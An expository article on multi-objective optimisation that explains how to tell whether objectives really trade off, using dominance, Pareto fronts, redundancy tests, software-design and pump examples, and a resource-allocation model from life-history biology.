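# How to tell whether the objectives given to an optimising system really trade off

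## What a real trade-off is, and why correlation does not settle it

An optimiser is any process that searches a set of possibilities and keeps the ones that score well. Examples include a numerical algorithm that picks the shape of a wing, natural selection in a population of plants, a company testing versions of a web page, and the training procedure that adjusts a language model. Usually more than one score matters. A car should be cheap and safe, and a software team wants to release changes quickly without breaking anything. Most of the vocabulary for asking whether two aims really compete comes from multi-objective optimisation, the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that handles such problems.

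In that vocabulary, an objective is a quantity that the system is told to raise or lower. A metric is the measurement that stands for it. A proxy is a measure that the system optimises in place of the one that matters.

Whoever sets the objectives has to decide how many to set. If two objectives always rise and fall together, one is enough, and the second only adds work. If they compete, the optimiser may sacrifice whichever one is left out. A strong positive correlation between the two measures in past data can be quite misleading about whether they compete, because the options that produce it may be ones that a competent optimiser would never pick.

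### Options, dominance and conflict

Suppose an optimiser must choose one of five ways of doing a job. Each is scored for speed and quality, and higher scores are better. An option is anything the system could choose. Here the options are working methods, but in other cases they could be actions, designs, policies or trained models.

| Option (speed, quality) | Options that dominate it |
|---|---|
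| (1,1) | (2,2), (3,3), (4,5), (5,4) |
| (2,2) | (3,3), (4,5), (5,4) |
| (3,3) | (4,5), (5,4) |
| (4,5) | none |
| (5,4) | none |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Someone who cares only about speed and quality has no reason to choose a dominated option. The Pareto front is the set of objective values of all the options that no other option dominates. In the example, it has two points, (4,5) and (5,4).

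Speed and quality rank (2,2) and (3,3) in the same order, but they rank (4,5) and (5,4) in opposite orders. Two objectives conflict over a set of options if they rank at least one pair in the set in opposite orders, so speed and quality conflict over these five options, though only because of one pair out of ten. The definition doesn't measure how bad the conflict is. Here, choosing between the two options in that pair means giving up one point on one objective to gain one point on the other, which might be too small a difference to matter.

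The terms "conflict" and "harmony" go back to Robin Purshouse and Peter Fleming, control engineers at the University of Sheffield. Their paper *Conflict, Harmony, and Independence* appeared in the conference volume *Evolutionary Multi-Criterion Optimization*, edited by Fonseca, Fleming and colleagues (2003). In a research report, *On the Evolutionary Optimisation of Many Conflicting Objectives*, Purshouse and Fleming (2003) describe conflict as a change to a solution that improves one objective and worsens another, and harmony as a change that improves both. They add that the same objectives can show both relationships in one problem. Chugh, Gaspar-Cunha and colleagues take a formal version from them in *Identifying Correlations in Understanding and Solving Many-Objective Optimisation Problems*, which explains why. Two objectives conflict if they order at least one pair of solutions oppositely,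 and are in harmony if they order at least one pair the same way. Either relationship is "total" only when every pair fits. The five options show both conflict and harmony by this definition.

A stricter sense of harmony is more useful for deciding what to optimise. Two objectives are in harmony in this sense if no available option is better than another on one objective and worse on the other. Speed and quality are in harmony over (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,5), but not if (5,4) is added, because it is faster than (4,5) and lower in quality.

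Harmony bears on whether both objectives are needed. An objective is redundant if the designer can drop it without changing which options dominate which. Over the first four options quality is redundant, since speed alone puts them in the same order. Over all five it isn't, because dropping quality makes (5,4) dominate (4,5). Harmony doesn't guarantee redundancy when there are ties. If two options are equally fast but differ in quality, the objectives don't rank them in opposite orders, yet speed alone can't separate them. With three or more objectives, redundancy depends on the whole set. If someone adds "speed plus quality" as a third objective, it conflicts with speed over some sets of options, but it is still redundant, because any option at least as good as another on both speed and quality is also at least as good on their sum.

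### Some loss, or an unavoidable loss

People who say that two aims trade off may mean either of two things. They may mean that some available action improves one aim and degrades the other, which is conflict. Or they may mean that any further gain in one has to come out of the other. That is a forced trade-off: from the present option, no available option improves one objective without worsening the other. (At an option that is best on everything the condition holds trivially, since there is nothing left to gain.)

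These claims differ most when the objectives are independent, meaning that a change in one has no effect on the other. Suppose a designer can set speed to 1 or 2 and, separately, quality to 1 or 2. The four options are (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2). Option (2,1) is better than (1,2) on speed but worse on quality, so the objectives conflict. A designer who moves from (1,2) to (2,1) gives up quality for speed, but could have gained the same speed without losing quality by choosing (2,2).

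Whether a trade-off is forced also depends on where the system starts. In the five-option example, a team at (3,3) can raise both scores by moving to either point on the front. A team at (4,5) can gain speed only by moving to (5,4) and losing a point of quality. Two such teams could disagree about whether gaining speed means losing quality, and each would be right about its own position.

Both answers depend on the set of options. Without (5,4), the conflict disappears. If instead (5,4) stays and a sixth option, (5,5), becomes available, say through a better tool, the objectives still conflict because they put (4,5) and (5,4) in opposite orders. But the trade-off at (4,5) is no longer forced, because (5,5) gives more speed without any loss on the other objective. So a claim that two objectives conflict, or that a loss was unavoidable, is incomplete unless it specifies the set of options.

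A textbook case from continuous optimisation shows the same thing with a single variable. *Using Artificial Intelligence Models in System Identification* (2013) considers two functions of x, both better when lower. Below zero, raising x improves both, and they are in harmony. Between 0 and 2, raising x improves one and worsens the other. The squared distance from 2 and the squared distance from 0 behave this way, and their correlation depends on the range of x. It is about 0.74 when x is drawn uniformly from −9 to 11, and −0.875 when x is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2.

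Averaging over regions can also hide a relationship altogether. *A Technique Based on Trade-off Maps*, by Rodrigo Lankaites Pinheiro, Dario Landa-Silva and Jason Atkin, plots two objectives that look independent when all the solutions are taken together. The two conflict in the lower half of the first objective's range and are in harmony in the upper half, so the overall correlation coefficient is close to zero.

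### How optimising can undo a correlation

Across the five options, speed and quality have a correlation of 0.9 by the usual measure, Pearson's coefficient, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Kendall's coefficient is easier to understand. It is the number of pairs that both scores put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Here nine pairs agree and one disagrees, which gives 0.8.

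Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues calculate Kendall's coefficient on the solutions a search has kept, and treat a value above 0.5 as a sign that a designer could combine two objectives into one. Speed and quality exceed that threshold across all five options here, but the coefficient is −1 across the two that a search would keep.

The reversal follows from discarding dominated options. With two objectives, if both scores rank a pair of options in the same order, one option is better on both speed and quality, so it dominates the other. Once an optimiser has discarded every dominated option, no such pair is left, and any remaining differences in speed and quality run in opposite directions. The 0.9 correlation came from the contrast between good and bad methods, and the optimiser removes the bad ones.

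Two objectives can have a strong positive correlation over all options and a correlation of −1 on the Pareto front. *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms for Problems with Different Degrees of Conflict*, a 2024 theory paper, contains a family of test problems that allows an exact calculation. Each option is a string of n ones and zeros. One objective counts the ones in the whole string. The other counts the ones in the first n − k positions and the zeros in the last k. The objectives conflict only on the last k positions, so k serves as the degree of conflict. Take n = 100 and k = 10. Over all possible strings the correlation is 1 − 2k/n, or 0.8, and anyone sampling strings at random would conclude that the objectives largely measure the same thing. On the Pareto front, the first 90 positions are all ones, so the strings differ only in the last 10, where the objectives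 conflict. The two scores always add up to 2n − k = 190, so each point gained on one is a point lost on the other, and the correlation is −1.

A front can have just one point. If (4,5) were the best option on both scores, the optimiser would go there and the correlation would do no harm. A weak optimiser also avoids the problem. If it only gets from (1,1) to (3,3), both scores rise at every step, so its record is a poor guide to what will happen with a stronger one.

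Choosing a better coefficient doesn't solve this problem. Chugh and colleagues constructed sets of 30 solutions in which two objectives were in total conflict. When the relationship was a straight line, Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients were both −1. When it was curved, Pearson's weakened to −0.91 while Kendall's stayed at −1, and they suggest that Kendall's may suit curved relationships better. That is a good reason to prefer Kendall's coefficient for a given set of solutions, but it doesn't help if the set consists mostly of solutions the optimiser is about to discard.

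### Three kinds of evidence

Most claims about whether two aims compete rest on correlations between two measures across people, teams, organisms or outputs that nobody has intervened on. *Performance trade-offs in manufacturing plants* (1997), for example, ranked 782 British plants within their industries on several measures of performance and tested whether plants that did well on one also did well on others. Such data can show that some plants score high on both measures, which disproves the claim that none can. It can also help predict one measure from another, as long as the population stays the same. But it can't show what a particular plant would lose by pushing harder on one measure. If some plants have better managers or newer machines, these may raise all their scores and produce a positive correlation, even if each plant, with the managers and machines it has, can improve on one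 measure only by doing worse on another. A negative correlation doesn't prove that a trade-off is forced either, since plants may have specialised without having to.

A treatment effect is the change that an intervention causes in a measure, compared with not intervening. Randomised experiments are the standard way to estimate it, and they remove the worry that better managers explain the result. If an intervention raises speed and lowers quality, the experiment has shown that the two objectives conflict, because the better option for one is the worse option for the other. The loss of quality may still have been unnecessary, because another intervention might have raised speed without it. If both measures rise, the experiment has shown that the starting point was not on the Pareto front, but not what will happen once the system reaches it.

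*Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) offers a way to measure this for a single action. The measure, which the paper calls internal conflict, adds up the sizes of the action's effects on each objective, ignoring sign, and takes the fraction of that total that disappears when positive and negative effects cancel. Moving from (3,3) to (4,5) has effects of +1 and +2, so nothing cancels and conflict is 0. Moving from (4,5) to (5,4) has effects of +1 and −1, so everything cancels and conflict is 1. The measure assumes that a point of speed and a point of quality are worth the same, which in practice someone has to decide. Another weakness is that the two moves get opposite scores although the objectives have not changed. An average effect over many teams has the same weakness, because it mixes teams that still have slack with teams that have none.

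The most direct evidence comes from a search of the options near the front. The investigator deliberately generates options, discards the dominated ones and checks how much each remaining gain in one objective worsens another. This settles the matter when one can list every option, as in the example, but usually one can't. Finding an option that is better on both objectives refutes a forced trade-off. If the search finds none, the trade-off is only more credible, since such an option may lie where nobody looked. Searching can also take a lot of computation. Purshouse and Fleming note that the number of samples needed to represent the front at a fixed resolution grows exponentially with the number of objectives, and Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues concede that having to solve the problem before analysing it could count as a weakness of their method.

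Even with a good sample of options, comparing objectives two at a time can miss a limit on how well an option can do on all of them. Lankaites Pinheiro and colleagues list 19 options with scores up to 100 on three objectives. The Kendall coefficients for the three pairs are −0.30, −0.33 and −0.33, well short of the −0.5 that the researchers treat as a strong conflict. Yet no option scores above 50 on all three objectives.

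Others have tried to measure conflict by the shape of the front. *LLM-Based Evaluation Planning for Heterogeneous Optimization* (2026) used one test problem with low conflict and one with high conflict. It describes rank correlation as often insufficient for telling them apart, and classes them by how sharply the front bends from one point to the next. The average turn was about 0.03 degrees for the standard problem ZDT1, which it classed as low in conflict, and 4.2 degrees for Kursawe, which it classed as high. Looking at the front is surely right, but the bend measures how much the rate of exchange between the objectives varies along the front, not whether improving one objective worsens the other. The front of the bit-string problem is a straight line, yet every gain in one objective along it brings an equal loss in the other.

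### Two ways to choose badly

Suppose a manager sees the correlation of 0.9 and tells the optimiser to maximise speed alone. Among the five recorded options it picks (5,4), which loses one point of quality compared with (4,5), and the manager may tolerate that. But suppose another method scores (6,0). No sensible person would try it, so it isn't in the records, and the correlation there is still 0.9. An optimiser told only to maximise speed will take (6,0). This is one way a measure can stop being a good guide once people optimise for it, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

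The manager's mistake was to drop quality when it was not redundant. Quality then became a hidden objective, which *Detecting Hidden and Irrelevant Objectives in Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization* defines as one that the decision-maker considers when judging solutions but the algorithm does not optimise. An irrelevant objective is one that the algorithm optimises but the decision-maker ignores. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* (2022) distinguishes both from redundant objectives, because redundancy depends on the structure of the problem, while whether an objective is hidden or irrelevant depends on what the decision-maker wants. The manager could therefore have cared a great deal about quality and still safely left it out, if it had been redundant over everything the optimiser could choose, including what it had not chosen yet. There are formal tests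 for redundancy, such as the one in *Objective reduction in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*, which checks whether omitting an objective changes which solutions dominate which others.

The opposite mistake is to accept a sacrifice that isn't necessary. Suppose a team whose current method scores (3,3) hears of one that scores (4,2), which is faster but produces worse work. The team believes that more speed always means lower quality, so it accepts the lost point as necessary for going faster. Moving from (3,3) to (4,2) does sacrifice quality for speed, but the team doesn't have to make that sacrifice, because (5,4) is available and beats its current method on both scores. An experiment comparing (3,3) with (4,2) would have given a sound estimate of the treatment effect and still confirmed the team's belief. Only looking at the other options would have corrected it.

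A stronger optimiser makes the manager's mistake worse because it is more likely to reach options like (6,0). It is more likely to help the team, because it can find (5,4) if quality is still one of its objectives.

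## Redundant objectives in engineering and software design

Engineers often give an optimiser more objectives than it needs. Zhen, Li and colleagues (2018) write in *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* that this can happen when an engineer adds an objective for a new requirement without looking closely at how it relates to the existing ones. Their examples of design problems with redundant objectives are gearboxes, storm drains and car structures.

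Extra objectives make the search harder. The more there are, the rarer it is for one option to match or beat another on all of them, so a search that discards dominated options has fewer to discard. *Many-Objective Software Remodularization using NSGA-III* (Mkaouer, Kessentini and colleagues, 2015) quotes an estimate that a suitable approximation of the Pareto front takes about 62,500 solutions with four objectives and about 1.7 billion with seven. Dropping a redundant objective can therefore save a lot of work, provided the engineer can tell that it is redundant.

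### Seven objectives for reorganising a program

Mkaouer and colleagues built a tool to reorganise large Java programs. Programmers group the classes in such a program into packages, but after years of hurried changes the grouping may no longer make much sense. The tool searches for a sequence of repairs, such as moving a class to another package or splitting a package in two, and scores the result on seven objectives. Four concern structure: fewer classes per package, fewer packages, fewer calls between packages (coupling) and more calls within them (cohesion). The other three are to keep classes with related meanings together, make few changes, and prefer changes like those programmers made to the same code in the past. The researchers tested the tool on four open-source programs and on one that Ford uses to suggest which vehicles its dealers should stock.

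To find out which objectives conflict, they optimised one at a time with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly recombines and mutates the better ones. They recorded the values of the other objectives at the start and after 300 generations. When they minimised the number of classes per package, the number of packages went up, so they counted those two objectives as conflicting. When they minimised the number of packages, the score for similarity to past changes also improved, so they counted those two as supporting each other.

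The six objectives other than similarity to past changes all conflicted with one another, giving 15 conflicting pairs. Similarity to past changes conflicted with the number of changes. It also conflicted with the number of classes per package, although only one of the two got worse when the other was optimised. This still counts as a conflict, because one pair of designs is enough to show one. The remaining four of the 21 pairs showed no sign of conflict, but the test can't establish that they are in harmony, because it compares only the beginning and end of each run.

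Some of the conflicts follow from arithmetic. If the number of classes is fixed, fewer classes per package means more packages. (The number is not quite fixed here, because the tool can also create classes.) With a fixed number of classes, any two designs with different numbers of packages rank in opposite orders on these two objectives, so neither design can dominate the other, however much better one is on the remaining five. Neither objective is then redundant, but giving the optimiser both removes most of its grounds for rejecting a bad design.

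The conflict between coupling and cohesion is odder, because moving a class to another package turns some calls between packages into calls within one, or the reverse, so one would expect coupling to fall whenever cohesion rises. There probably is a conflict, but lowering coupling from its level in the original design didn't require giving up cohesion. The researchers compared their tool with five other methods, and every method improved both measures on every program. On Xerces-J, a library for reading XML files, their tool's median result had 69 fewer calls between packages than the original design and 72 more calls within them. The evidence for a conflict is that the method with the better median coupling sometimes had the worse median cohesion. Of the 15 pairs of methods, this was true of one pair on Xerces-J, five on the Ford program and none on two of the other programs.

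Mkaouer and colleagues concluded from their list of conflicts that all seven objectives were necessary. They reasoned that an objective can be redundant if it doesn't conflict with another objective and both conflict with the same remaining ones. No two objectives met that condition. Similarity to past changes had two conflicts, while every other objective had at least five. This is a reasonable way to look for duplicates, but because it compares objectives two at a time, it can miss an objective that is redundant because of two others taken together.

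### An objective that conflicts with all the others and is still redundant

Suppose an engineer has four pump designs and wants both the building cost and the running cost to be low. Someone suggests adding total cost as a third objective.

| Design | Building cost | Running cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Every pair of objectives conflicts. A is cheaper to build than B but costs more in total, D is cheaper to run than C but costs more in total, and ranking the four designs by building cost gives the reverse of ranking them by running cost. Total cost has a correlation of only about 0.17 with each of the other two objectives. Neither a list of conflicts nor a table of correlations would lead anyone to drop total cost.

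It is still redundant, like the sum of speed and quality in the earlier example. Zhen and colleagues state a general theorem: if a third objective, f3 = h(f1, f2), is added to two conflicting objectives, f1 and f2, and h never decreases when either input increases, the set of Pareto-optimal options stays the same. The short proof shows something slightly stronger, that no dominance relation changes.

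Suppose option x is at least as good as option y on both costs, so that f1(x) ≤ f1(y) and f2(x) ≤ f2(y). Since h never decreases,

h(f1(x), f2(x)) ≤ h(f1(y), f2(x)) ≤ h(f1(y), f2(y)),

which means that f3(x) ≤ f3(y). So if x dominates y on f1 and f2, it also dominates y on all three. Now suppose instead that x dominates y on all three. Then x is at least as good as y on f1 and f2. The two options can't be equal on both, because f3 would then be equal as well and x would not be better on anything. So x is strictly better on f1 or f2, and it dominates y on those two alone.

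The theorem covers any weighted sum of the two costs with positive weights, and the larger of the two, but not their difference. C dominates a new design E whose building and running costs are both 2, because C costs the same to build and less to run. If the engineer adds "building cost minus running cost" as a third quantity to minimise, C scores 1 and E scores 0, so C no longer dominates E. In the software case, the ratio of cohesion to coupling would be redundant as an eighth objective, because more cohesion and less coupling both raise it.

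An engineer who knows the formula for an objective can apply the theorem without looking at any data, and the answer holds for designs nobody has thought of yet. Often, though, the engineer has only a set of designs and their scores, without a formula.

### Comparing dominance with and without an objective

Dimo Brockhoff and Eckart Zitzler developed the most direct test for that situation, in *Objective reduction in evolutionary multiobjective optimization*, and related papers. Chugh and colleagues describe it in their review of the field. In outline, it works like this:

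1. For every pair of options, note whether one is at least as good as the other on all the objectives.
2. Remove one objective and do the same again. Every relation from step 1 is still there, but new ones may have appeared.
3. If there are no new relations, the objective is redundant over these options.
4. If there are new ones, look at each option that now seems at least as good as another, and measure how much worse it is on the objective that was removed. The largest of these amounts is the error, which Brockhoff and Zitzler call δ.

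Removing total cost from the pump example produces no new relations, so the error is zero. Removing building cost produces several. For example, D appears to dominate A because it is cheaper to run and has the same total cost, but it costs 4 more to build. This difference is the full range of building costs in the table, so an engineer who dropped building cost as an objective could choose the design that is most expensive to build.

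The error is most useful when an objective is nearly redundant. Take four other pumps with building cost, running cost and weight of (1,2,8), (2,1,8), (8,9,1) and (9,8,1). None dominates another. Building cost and running cost have a correlation of 0.96, so dropping one of them seems reasonable, but neither is strictly redundant. Without running cost, (1,2,8) dominates (2,1,8). The error from dropping running cost is 1, on a scale that runs from 1 to 9. Unlike the correlation, this figure lets the engineer decide whether one unit of running cost justifies keeping a third objective.

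Brockhoff and Zitzler turn this into two computational problems. A designer can fix the largest acceptable error and look for the smallest set of objectives that stays within it, or fix the number of objectives and look for the ones that give the smallest error. Seven objectives give only 127 sets to check, but the number roughly doubles with each further objective. The designer also has to put the objectives on comparable scales first, since an error of 1 means something different in euros and in kilograms. Because δ is a maximum, a single unusual pair of options can determine it.

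The test's result is more secure when it shows that an objective is needed than when it shows that one is redundant. Whether one option dominates another depends only on those two options, so if a pair shows that an objective is needed, adding more options can't change that. A finding of redundancy is provisional, because a new option may form a pair that shows the objective is needed. The error can grow but not shrink as options are added.

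For the same reason, the test needs only one pair of options that reveals a trade-off, and poor options don't mask it as they can in a correlation. Suppose the original table also included three bad pumps, with building and running costs of (6,6), (8,8) and (10,10). The correlation between the two costs would go from −0.94 to about 0.80, but the dominance test would still show that neither cost can be dropped. If the engineer had looked only at the three bad pumps, both methods would have given the wrong answer.

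Mkaouer and colleagues define redundancy in the same way, but they use their list of pairwise conflicts to infer that none of their seven objectives is redundant. To prove this, they would have needed to remove each objective in turn and compare the dominance relations among the designs their search had produced. They may well be right, since nothing in the definitions suggests that one objective is a combination of others. But every run of their conflict test starts from randomly generated candidates, so some of the conflicts may hold only between poor designs and good ones.

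Other researchers have looked for versions of the dominance test that need less computation. Singh and colleagues, whose method Chugh and colleagues also describe, search only for the corners of the Pareto front, then drop an objective and count what fraction of the solutions remain non-dominated. In the pump example, all four solutions remain non-dominated without total cost, but only two do without building cost. The user has to choose a threshold for this fraction, and the order in which the method tries the objectives can affect which ones it keeps. It can also discard an objective that matters only in the middle of the front, as *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* points out. In *Objective Reduction in Many-Objective Optimization*, Yuan, Ong and colleagues treat the reduction itself as a trade-off, minimising both the number of objectives and the error.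 That seems sensible, because the designer can see how much error each further omission adds and needn't fix a tolerance in advance.

### Reading conflict from correlations

Other methods use the correlation matrix, the table of correlations between every pair of objectives across the good solutions a search has found. Kalyanmoy Deb and Dhish Saxena were among the first to do this, using principal components analysis. This technique finds the direction in which the solutions vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Each direction, or component, gives every objective a weight. If two objectives have weights of opposite sign, one tends to improve as the other gets worse.

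Chugh and colleagues set out the steps of a later version by Saxena and colleagues. For each component, the algorithm keeps the objective with the largest weight and every objective whose weight has the opposite sign. If all the weights have the same sign, it keeps the two objectives with the largest weights. It drops any objective that no component selects. It then looks for groups of duplicates among the remaining objectives, meaning objectives that correlate above a threshold and have the same pattern of positive and negative correlations with all the others. It calculates the threshold from the share of the data's variation that lies along the main component.

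When applied to the four pumps, these steps wrongly keep total cost. The main component accounts for about 65% of the variation. Its weights for building cost and running cost have opposite signs and its weight for total cost is zero, so an engineer who stopped there would correctly drop total cost. But on the component that accounts for the other 35%, all three weights have the same sign and total cost has by far the largest, so the algorithm keeps it. The search for duplicates doesn't remove total cost either, because total cost correlates weakly with both of the other costs.

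The matrix shows that the three costs vary along only two components, so an exact linear formula must connect them. This is not enough to show redundancy, because the same would be true if the third objective were building cost minus running cost, which is not redundant.

*Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* lists further weaknesses of the approach, which doesn't guarantee that dominance relations survive, handles curved relationships badly, and depends heavily on having a good approximation of the front. Saxena and colleagues addressed the curvature with a second algorithm that flattens the data before analysing it. The paper also cites Costa and Oliveira, who found that objectives marked as redundant by principal component analysis could still carry information about trade-offs. An advantage of correlations is that small measurement errors hardly change them,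 whereas a small error can create or remove a dominance relation. A designer with noisy data could get much of this benefit from the dominance test by allowing a small δ.

Some designs take so much time or money to evaluate that an engineer can test only a few. In such cases, engineers can use Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The model predicts an objective's value for untried designs, with a measure of uncertainty, and the algorithm uses these predictions to choose the next trial. In *Many Objective Bayesian Optimization*, Asencio Martín and Garrido-Merchán (2021) propose to stop evaluating an objective once the predictions for it are close enough to those for another.

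Their distance between two objectives is a weighted sum of three parts: the gap between the predicted values, the gap between the uncertainties, and one minus the correlation between the predicted values. Before measuring the first gap, the algorithm stretches and shifts one set of predicted values to fit the other as well as possible. It does this because a difference of scale shouldn't count; a cost and twice that cost, for example, have the same minimum. They report that, in experiments on artificial and real problems, dropping objectives this way saved evaluations without significantly harming the final result.

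This method also compares objectives in pairs, so it would keep total cost in the pump example. It can also miss a redundant objective that is related nonlinearly to another. For example, an objective and its cube rank every option identically, but scaling and shifting one can't make its values match the other's. More seriously, most of the points at which the algorithm compares predictions may be poor designs. Two objectives could agree on those designs but conflict near the front, and an engineer who had stopped measuring one of them would have no new data to reveal the conflict.

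### Conflict in only part of the range

Zhen and colleagues constructed a problem with three objectives, two of which are identical over half the range of one design variable and conflict over the other half. An engineer who searched only the first half would conclude, correctly for those designs, that one of the two was redundant.

They also describe problems that have too many objectives although none of them can be dropped. Suppose the engineer splits the pump's running cost into the part within a budget of 2 and the overrun above it, which makes three objectives with building cost. For A the two parts are 2 and 2, for B 2 and 0, for C 1 and 0, and for D 0 and 0. If the engineer drops the overrun, A dominates B, although A is the only design that goes over budget. If the engineer drops the part within budget, B dominates C and D, although they are cheaper to run. If the engineer drops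 building cost, D dominates all the others. But adding the two parts together gives running cost again, and two objectives are enough. A method that only chooses which objectives to keep can't find this solution. Zhen and colleagues ran ten evolutionary algorithms on five problems with these kinds of redundancy and concluded that none solved them effectively.

In *Analysis of Objectives Relationships in Multiobjective Problems Using Trade-Off Region Maps*, Pinheiro, Landa-Silva and Atkin look for local patterns in real data. They set a threshold for each objective, label each solution good or bad on that objective, and count the solutions with each combination of labels. Four objectives give 16 combinations, which they lay out in a grid.

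They tried this on versions of the knapsack problem, in which the task is to choose among 1,000 items to maximise four kinds of profit without exceeding certain weight limits. One set of data was random, and another came from scheduling home health care. The two sets are hard to tell apart by their correlations. Averaged over five instances, Kendall's coefficient for each pair of objectives lay between −0.01 and −0.31 in the random data and between −0.20 and −0.25 in the health-care data, so an analyst might reasonably treat the objectives as close to independent in both.

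The map for the random data had solutions in all 16 combinations, including some that were good on all four objectives, whereas no solution in the health-care data was good on more than two. Among the solutions the search kept, the worst value on an objective was typically about 23% below the best in the random data and about 85% below it in the health-care data. So a planner working with the health-care data has to choose which two objectives to do well on, and may lose a great deal on the others.

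The map depends on the thresholds, which here were 1% above the average for each objective, and on the search. The health-care solutions stopped short of the highest values on every objective, which Pinheiro and colleagues attributed to the limits of their algorithms. An empty cell in the grid may therefore mean that no such solution exists, or only that the search didn't find one.

### Objectives that turn out to matter

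Suppose the engineer also measures how noisy the four pumps are, and the readings happen to match the total costs: 4, 3, 3 and 4. The dominance test then classes noise as redundant, with an error of zero. The engineer drops it and runs the optimiser again, which finds a new pump with a building cost of 1 and a running cost of 1. The new pump dominates B and C on both costs, but its noise level is 9, six more than either of them, and the remaining objectives don't penalise it for this. Dropping total cost could never cause this problem, because its formula also holds for the new pump, whereas noise matched the formula only on the pumps the engineer had already measured.

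Pinheiro and colleagues suggest a precaution for a similar case, in which an objective hardly varies among the good solutions and so seems safe to ignore. Because it may still vary a great deal elsewhere, they advise removing the objective, running the optimiser again, and measuring the removed objective on the new solutions. If it still hardly varies, the designer can leave it out. The same check would have caught the noisy pump with one more run and a set of noise measurements. It seems worth doing whenever the case for dropping an objective rests on data rather than a formula.

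Sometimes an objective is left out from the start rather than dropped later. Most earlier tools for reorganising software used only coupling, cohesion and similar measures of structure. Mkaouer and colleagues illustrate the danger with GanttProject, a project-scheduling program whose largest package has more than 40 classes. Moving some of them into the package that handles documents would improve the structural scores but make the program harder to understand, because those classes have nothing to do with documents.

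The researchers asked 15 people, mostly graduate students in software engineering, to judge samples of the proposed changes. They judged 88% of the seven-objective tool's changes coherent in meaning, compared with between 51% and 70% for two earlier search-based tools that scored structure but not meaning. Part of the gap may be due to the older tools only being able to move classes, while the new one had several more operations. The seven-objective tool did slightly worse on structure, as one would expect if the older tools had been improving structure at the expense of meaning.

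In that case the people who understood the code could see what was missing. *Detection of Hidden Objectives and Interactive Objective Reduction* offers a way to detect a missing objective from a decision-maker's choices. If they prefer one solution to another that dominates it on every modelled objective, either they have made a mistake or something outside the model matters. The paper's example is a program that plans school meals by cost, nutrition and variety. Someone may dislike a menu that scores well on all three and be unable to explain why. The reason might be that the menu repeats a particular food group, and the program doesn't score that repetition separately.

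Their algorithm pauses during the search and shows the decision-maker a few solutions, with their values on every potentially relevant objective, including those it isn't currently optimising. The decision-maker ranks the solutions. The algorithm then calculates how strongly each objective correlates with the ranking, starts optimising the most strongly correlated ones and stops optimising those that seem not to matter. The authors report that, in tests on artificial problems with simulated decision-makers, the algorithm quickly replaced irrelevant objectives with relevant ones and significantly improved the final solutions.

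Real people are less consistent than a simulated decision-maker, so the results may be optimistic. The simpler version of the calculation also looks at each objective separately, so total cost could look relevant because it correlates with the engineer's ranking, even if building cost and running cost were already on the list. The algorithm can only pick from objectives that someone has listed. If nobody had measured noise, the engineer's rejection of the cheap new pump would show that something was missing, but the engineer would still have to work out what it was.

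## Growth and reproduction: a strict trade-off behind a positive correlation

An animal can't use the energy it puts into eggs or milk to grow, store fat or fight disease. That constraint is the basis for much of life-history theory, which studies how organisms divide their lives between growth, reproduction and survival. Within a species, animals that reproduce more than others often also grow more or live longer, although the obvious prediction from the constraint is the reverse. Winder, Simons and Burke (2025) pooled studies of wild birds in *No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* and found that parents with naturally larger clutches were more likely to survive to the next year.

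Either the constraint is weaker than it looks, or something hides it. Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong showed in *Acquisition and allocation of resources* (1986) how easily the second can happen.

### One budget with two uses

In their model, an organism acquires resources T, gives a share B, between 0 and 1, to reproduction, and puts the rest into growth. If each trait equals the resources it receives, reproduction is TB and growth is T(1 − B), so the two always add up to T. An organism with 10 units can divide them 5 and 5, or 6 and 4, but it can't have 6 and 5. Adding one unit of reproduction always reduces growth by one unit, so the trade-off is forced whatever the initial split.

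Growth and reproduction can still rise together across different organisms. If two organisms each split their resources evenly, one that acquires 13 units has 6.5 for each trait, while one that acquires 7 has 3.5 for each. The first does better on both traits, although neither organism could improve one without giving up some of the other. Whether the traits are positively or negatively related across a whole population depends on how much its members differ in T and how much in B.

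The covariance of the two traits captures this. It is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and it has the same sign as Pearson's correlation. Let M be the mean of T and m the mean of B, and assume that T and B are independent. Then

cov(TB, T(1 − B)) = E[T²] · E[B(1 − B)] − M²m(1 − m),

where E means the average over the population. Since E[T²] = M² + var(T) and E[B(1 − B)] = m(1 − m) − var(B), this becomes

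(M² + var(T)) · (m(1 − m) − var(B)) − M²m(1 − m) = var(T) m(1 − m) − var(B)(M² + var(T)).

Among organisms with the same T, only B varies, so the covariance between growth and reproduction is −T²var(B). The negative term is the average of this over the population. The positive term comes from comparing groups with different totals, because average reproduction, mT, and average growth, (1 − m)T, both increase with T.

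Two hypothetical populations each have a mean T of 10, a mean B of 0.5 and a standard deviation of B of 0.1, and differ only in how much T varies.

| Standard deviation of T | Positive term | Negative term | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | −1.09 | +1.16 | +0.35 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −1.01 | −0.76 | −0.60 |

The correlation changes sign when the standard deviation of T is about 2.04. But in both populations, every organism gives up one unit of growth for each extra unit of reproduction. Raising every organism's B by 0.1 would increase average reproduction by 1 and reduce average growth by 1 in both populations.

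The model assumes, for convenience, that the share of food an animal spends on breeding doesn't depend on how much food it gets. This may be wrong, since a well-fed animal might also spend a larger share on breeding. The model also assumes the trade-off, so it proves that a strict trade-off can lie behind a positive correlation, but not that one usually does. Biologists can't find that out just by comparing individuals in their natural state.

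### Adding chicks to a nest

Experiments on brood size come close to changing B directly. Researchers add chicks to some nests and remove them from others, then record which parents are alive the following year. Because the researchers decide how many chicks each pair raises, the parents with large broods are no longer the ones that had the most food.

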